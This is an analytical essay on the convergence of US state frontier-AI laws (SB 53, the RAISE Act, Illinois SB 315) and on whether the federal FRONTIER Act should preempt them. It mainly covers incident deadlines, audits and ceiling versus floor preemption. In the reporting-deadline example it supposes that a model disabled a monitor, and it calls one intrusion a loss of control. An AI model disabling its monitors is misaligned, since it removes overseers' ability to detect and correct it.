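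The democratic complaint still has force. About four-fifths of Americans live outside California, New York and Illinois and had no say in these laws. More people would have a say if more states joined, but each new state would be under pressure to accept text that California had already written. Lehane himself argues that a national framework would serve the country best.

### What happened with data-breach laws

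States have converged on a Californian technology law before. In July 2003, California began requiring businesses to tell residents when an unauthorised person acquired their unencrypted personal information. In autumn 2004, the data broker ChoicePoint discovered that criminals had obtained people's records from it, and in February 2005 it notified about 35,000 Californians. After a public outcry, it also notified roughly 110,000 people in other states. Other legislatures soon began passing their own versions of California's law, and Alabama and South Dakota were the last to do so, in 2018. Over those years, Congress considered many general breach-notification bills but passed none, though it set rules for particular sectors such as health care.

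The basic duty to notify people of a data breach became universal without federal preemption, but the details never became uniform. Florida generally gives businesses 30 days to notify people, while Texas gives them 60. Florida also excuses a business from notifying people if it properly concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm them, and California has no such general exception. States kept changing their laws long after the basic duty was settled. California had no fixed deadline until 2026, when it began requiring notice within 30 days.

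Some breach laws even conflict with each other, which the frontier laws do not. California requires the letter to affected residents to include a general description of what happened, while Massachusetts forbids its letter from describing the nature of the breach. No single letter can satisfy both states, so companies send different letters depending on where the affected people live.

The differences cost money because, after a large breach, lawyers have to compare dozens of definitions and deadlines, prepare several versions of the notice and file separate reports with state officials. The savings from a uniform law are hard to estimate, since the usual estimates of a breach's cost combine notification with the investigation, lost customers and other expenses. Businesses have nevertheless continued to operate in all fifty states.

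This history supports both sides. States can agree on a basic duty without Congress, as New York's supporters hope, but the critics are right that copying a law doesn't stop the versions from diverging later. Frontier developers are better off in one respect, because breach laws apply to almost every business that holds personal data, even small ones, while the heavier frontier duties apply only to a few very large companies. But they would find directly contradictory state requirements much harder to manage, because a company can send different breach notices to residents of Boston and Los Angeles, while a framework it publishes online for California is visible in every other state.

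## Does convergence weaken the case for federal preemption?

The alignment of state laws may weaken the case for federal preemption, because the states have already created much of the uniformity that preemption would provide. It may instead strengthen the case, because Congress could enact a text that several states have accepted. Or it may hardly matter, because supporters of preemption have other reasons, such as national security, federal expertise, the effect of one state's law on the rest of the country, or opposition to the rules themselves.

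Events in Washington since December 2025 give some support to each conclusion. Aligning the RAISE Act with SB 53 has removed most of the argument that frontier developers face contradictory state rules, and it has given Congress a draft to work from. It has not settled whether states may go further than Congress, the question that has caused the most trouble for federal bills.

### Executive Order 14365 and its task force

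President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

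Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, she planned in her memo to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override them, or that they are otherwise illegal. The task force cannot displace a state law by itself. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it expressly barred states from regulating prices and routes. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that Congress has passed nothing similar for AI, so the administration has to rely on litigation and coordination between its own departments.

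The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Its best-known case against a state AI law concerned Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's xAI challenged that law on 9 April 2026, and the department joined the lawsuit two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because the law required companies to prevent unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled.

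That argument would not work against SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, since neither deals with discrimination. One of xAI's own arguments is more relevant. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that xAI invoked the Pike test, under which a court weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Alignment makes this argument harder to use against the frontier laws because a developer that can use the same documents in both states faces a smaller burden. A court could still find one state's law too burdensome without considering any other state's.

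On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried another route to preemption by seeking comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly preempts state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

### What the White House objected to

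On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hochul had announced her agreement to follow SB 53 three months earlier, and she signed the rewritten RAISE Act a week after the framework. The administration still wanted to replace state rules with a federal standard even though two of the largest states had agreed on most of their frontier rules.

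The phrase "minimally burdensome national standard" combines two aims, uniform rules and light ones. An exchange with Utah the month before suggests that the White House cared more about keeping rules light. Utah Representative Doug Fiefia's bill, HB 286, used the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same 15-day deadline for incident reports. If the White House had mainly feared inconsistency, it should have objected to this bill less than to most others. Instead, its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

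The bill also required child protection plans for large chatbots, which SB 53 does not, and the White House may have objected to that. But Utah could have deleted the requirement, so it probably doesn't explain why the White House called the bill unfixable. The letter is better evidence that the administration opposed the basic duties, or opposed any state imposing them, and convergence between state laws wouldn't resolve either objection.

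### How much uniformity is left for Congress to supply

Even with the two state laws aligned, a federal law with ceiling preemption would let developers report an incident to one government and face one set of penalties for failing to report it. Developers would also know that no state could add a reporting duty the following year. But these gains are much smaller than they would have been in 2025, when New York's legislature had voted to bar releases that California would allow.

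Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wants a federal law that would displace very little state law. At a panel on 1 December 2026, he said Congress should match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct disagreements, as Keith reports. Under that doctrine, a federal law overrides a state rule if a company cannot obey both, or if the state rule obstructs the federal one. The alignment makes Butler's proposal more practical, because a federal law built from the states' shared text would probably not conflict with their laws. But a developer would have to report to a federal agency as well as to each state.

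By 23 July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws with nearly the same definitions. That day, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the lawmakers' summary still gave avoiding a patchwork as a reason for the bill.

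The sponsors had reason to worry about future state laws. Illinois had added compulsory audits less than three weeks earlier, and another state could add a different requirement. Convergence therefore weakens the case for preemption based on existing differences between state laws more than the case based on future ones.

### The state text as a draft for Congress

Obernolte and Trahan first released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the draft used the states' $500 million revenue threshold, and that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper saw signs of the California, New York and Illinois laws in its frontier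 provisions. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt those three laws.

The sponsors then moved the frontier safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July, when the House sent it to two committees. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June, but that was the month of the discussion draft.

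The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from state laws. It uses their definition of catastrophic risk, with small changes, and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, which starts from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Its ownership statement is very close to New York's, including the five-year list of former owners. Its rules for compliance audits closely match those in Illinois, and would likewise allow a developer to forbid the auditor to take notes.

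| | State laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has the heavier duties** | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| **Stolen weights and loss of control** | Reportable only if someone is injured | Reportable without any injury |
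| **Incident deadline** | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |
| **Outside checks** | Annual compliance audit in Illinois only | Annual compliance audit; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier |
| **Misleading statements** | Barred for any statement about catastrophic risk | Barred in specific documents, such as transparency reports, disclosure statements and the largest developers' post-assessment reports |
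| **Whistleblower protections** | California and Illinois | None |
| **Power to stop a model** | None | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million in California; $1 million, then $3 million in New York and Illinois | $10 million for violating an emergency order and $1 million for most other violations, with each day counting separately |

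The bill is stricter than the state laws in most respects. A licensed verifier would have to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Illinois auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own framework and the other rules. The verifier would report at least every six months on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months.

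Under the bill, the Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable 90-day periods. This emergency power would restore, in a different form, something New York gave up when it rewrote the RAISE Act. The bill's incident definition would also have made the Hugging Face intrusion much easier to classify, because the intrusion looks like a loss of control and the bill would not require anyone to have been hurt.

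The FRONTIER Act also brings back a spending test, which Hochul had replaced with a revenue test in New York. A young company that has earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion developing AI would have lighter duties under the state laws and heavier ones under the FRONTIER Act. The reverse is true for a company that earned $600 million last year but has spent only $800 million on AI development over three years.

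The bill shows that state convergence was useful to Congress. The sponsors could borrow the states' definition of catastrophic risk and their incident report design, and pick the stricter version where the states differed. They also took audits from Illinois, which had gone further than the earlier state laws. If Congress had enacted a ceiling based on SB 53 at the start of 2026, Illinois could not have added its audits, and Congress would have had one less model to copy.

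However, an agreed text has not led to quick legislation. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. But the package's three-year preemption of state laws on AI development had drawn the most opposition.

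The critics quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* make the same distinction. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, said she would welcome serious regulation of dangerous AI but would not accept limits on the states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called tying state lawmakers' hands "a generational mistake". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. Convergence had made it easier to agree on rules for developers, but these critics were objecting to the loss of state authority.

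### What the FRONTIER Act would do to the state laws

Section 9(b) bars a state from adopting or enforcing a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. This clause has no end date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years.

The bill does not define a "new" obligation. The word could refer to obligations created after the federal law, in which case SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would survive but DIGIT could not add to them. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, which suggests that the sponsors meant to displace existing laws too. A court would give more weight to the statute than to a summary, so if the sponsors want to displace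 existing laws, they should say so in the bill.

If the clause does displace existing laws, it could leave a gap. Preemption would begin when the president signed the bill, because the clause has no later start date. Developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. For up to six months, New York could not require a developer to report an incident, and the developer might have nowhere to report it federally.

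The clause also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the bill's federal duties apply only to developers that exceed a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The bill would not require incident reports about a small but dangerous biology model, and states could not require them either. Newsom warned about the danger of smaller, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047. The gap could grow, because the federal official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it.

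Some state duties would survive preemption. California's whistleblower protections fall outside all three areas, and New York's ownership statement probably does too. A developer might therefore have to file nearly the same ownership details with both New York and the federal government. Attorneys general could opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue under the federal law, so New York's new enforcement unit would still have work, though DIGIT would lose much of its role.

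More surprisingly, the clause does not mention limits on releasing models. If New York restored the June 2025 bar on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, that rule would not require disclosure, an audit or an incident report, and neither would Hochul's proposed kill switch requirement. A developer could argue that such a law interferes with the Secretary's emergency power, and a court might agree. But on its face, the clause displaces the duties on which the states have largely converged and leaves them free to impose others on which they could differ much more. The June draft's freeze on laws about AI development would have covered both kinds of duty.

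### A 15-day federal deadline under a ceiling and a floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline that changes section 9(b) to floor preemption, so stricter state laws would stand. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a *Politico* report that she may advance this version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

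Suppose Congress chose a 15-day deadline, instead of the 72 hours in the bill. At 15:00 on Tuesday 2 March 2027, a developer recovers logs showing that its model disabled a monitor, and it now reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. If the federal and California periods both start then, the deadlines are:

| | Federal report | New York report | California report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling** | 17 March | Not required | Not required |
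| **Floor** | 17 March | 5 March, 15:00 | 17 March, if the floor leaves equally strict state rules in force |

Under the ceiling, the developer files one report, and the authorities may wait twelve days longer for it. Under the floor, New York still learns about the incident on Friday, but the developer must file two or three reports. It would probably send them all by Friday, as it would without a federal law, so New York's deadline would in practice become the national one.

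The California entry is uncertain because Trahan's outline, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, mentions only state laws that are more protective or weaker than the federal one, and SB 53's deadline would be exactly as strict. If the federal floor left identical state rules in force, developers would still have to file the duplicate report, even if the two laws matched perfectly. Cal OES could solve this by designating the federal standard under SB 53's equivalence clause, but it would not have to.

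Under the bill's actual 72-hour deadline, New York's ordinary deadline would match the federal one, and a floor would override California's weaker one. The choice between a ceiling and a floor would matter when a state next changed its law. If New York shortened its deadline to 48 hours in 2028, a ceiling would block the change and a floor would allow it. A floor protects stricter state rules by allowing state laws to differ, including in ways not yet proposed.

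It may also be hard to decide which law is stricter. In the 15-day example, New York's deadline is shorter, but the FRONTIER Act's definition would also require developers to report stolen weights even if no one has been hurt. If Congress compares the reporting rules as a whole, New York's could count as weaker because they cover fewer incidents. If it compares them provision by provision, New York keeps its deadline and developers follow a mixture of the two laws. Unless Congress specifies which method to use and who applies it, courts will have to decide one provision at a time.

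The change would probably make the bill less useful to the companies that want preemption. CCIA has estimated large savings from displacing state AI laws, and its president, Schruers, told the December panel that companies need a consistent standard in all 50 states. A floor would not guarantee one. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA was not among the nine organisations Trahan's office quoted praising the original bill in July.

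### National security, expertise and interstate effects

Several arguments for federal action would be just as strong if every state law were identical. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports that when Trump signed the executive order, he described AI as a race that either the United States or China would win. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, combined this argument with the patchwork objection, warning that fifty different state laws could make the country fall behind China. If the laws were identical, her argument would depend on whether the duties themselves slow American companies down, and the FRONTIER Act has more of those duties than any state law.

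The expertise argument is better, since federal agencies can test models using classified information and state agencies generally cannot. A national government is also better placed to order a company to suspend a model used across the country. These are good reasons for Congress to create the federal powers in the bill, but not to stop California from requiring a public transparency report. State and federal officials can both have the same report, and both state laws let developers redact it for national security reasons.

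Preemption would be easier to defend where state action interferes with a federal response. During a serious incident, a developer might have to answer questions from three state agencies while federal officials try to contain a model. Congress could address this without taking away the states' power to set other duties, for instance by letting one report satisfy every government.

The interstate argument is that people in other states have no say in rules written in California and New York. A federal law would give their representatives a vote, which is probably the best reason for Congress to act even if the states agree completely. But this argument supports a ceiling only if Congress also decides that no state should go further. Congress could reasonably set a national minimum instead, and every state's representatives would get a vote on that too.

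Some supporters of state authority already accept a larger federal role in this area. Fiefia wants states to keep regulating children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but he told the panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He criticised the three-year preemption period because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith attributes that period to the FRONTIER Act, but that bill's preemption would be permanent. The three-year period comes from the June draft.

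### The governors and the new Congress

On 22 November 2026, the National Governors Association called for a national framework that preserves states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes a bipartisan agreement that Washington should oversee risks of national and international scope, while states govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is a national risk, so if this division were followed strictly, the frontier laws would be the easiest state AI laws to hand over to Congress. The governors did not go that far, because federal oversight of a risk need not exclude state rules about it.

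The November elections made a federal floor more likely than it was in July. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They also won six more governorships and took full control of six more states, which could produce more state AI laws before Congress agrees on a federal one. California voters elected Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, to the House. Crowell & Moring report that he wants federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protections, the last of which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

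Trump can still veto a bill, and he has spent a year asking for a light national standard. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. A law that adds federal duties and keeps stricter state ones would be hard for him to sign, while many Democrats would struggle to support a federal ceiling on state duties. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

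None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law soon. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within a year, and Butler did not expect a president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes.
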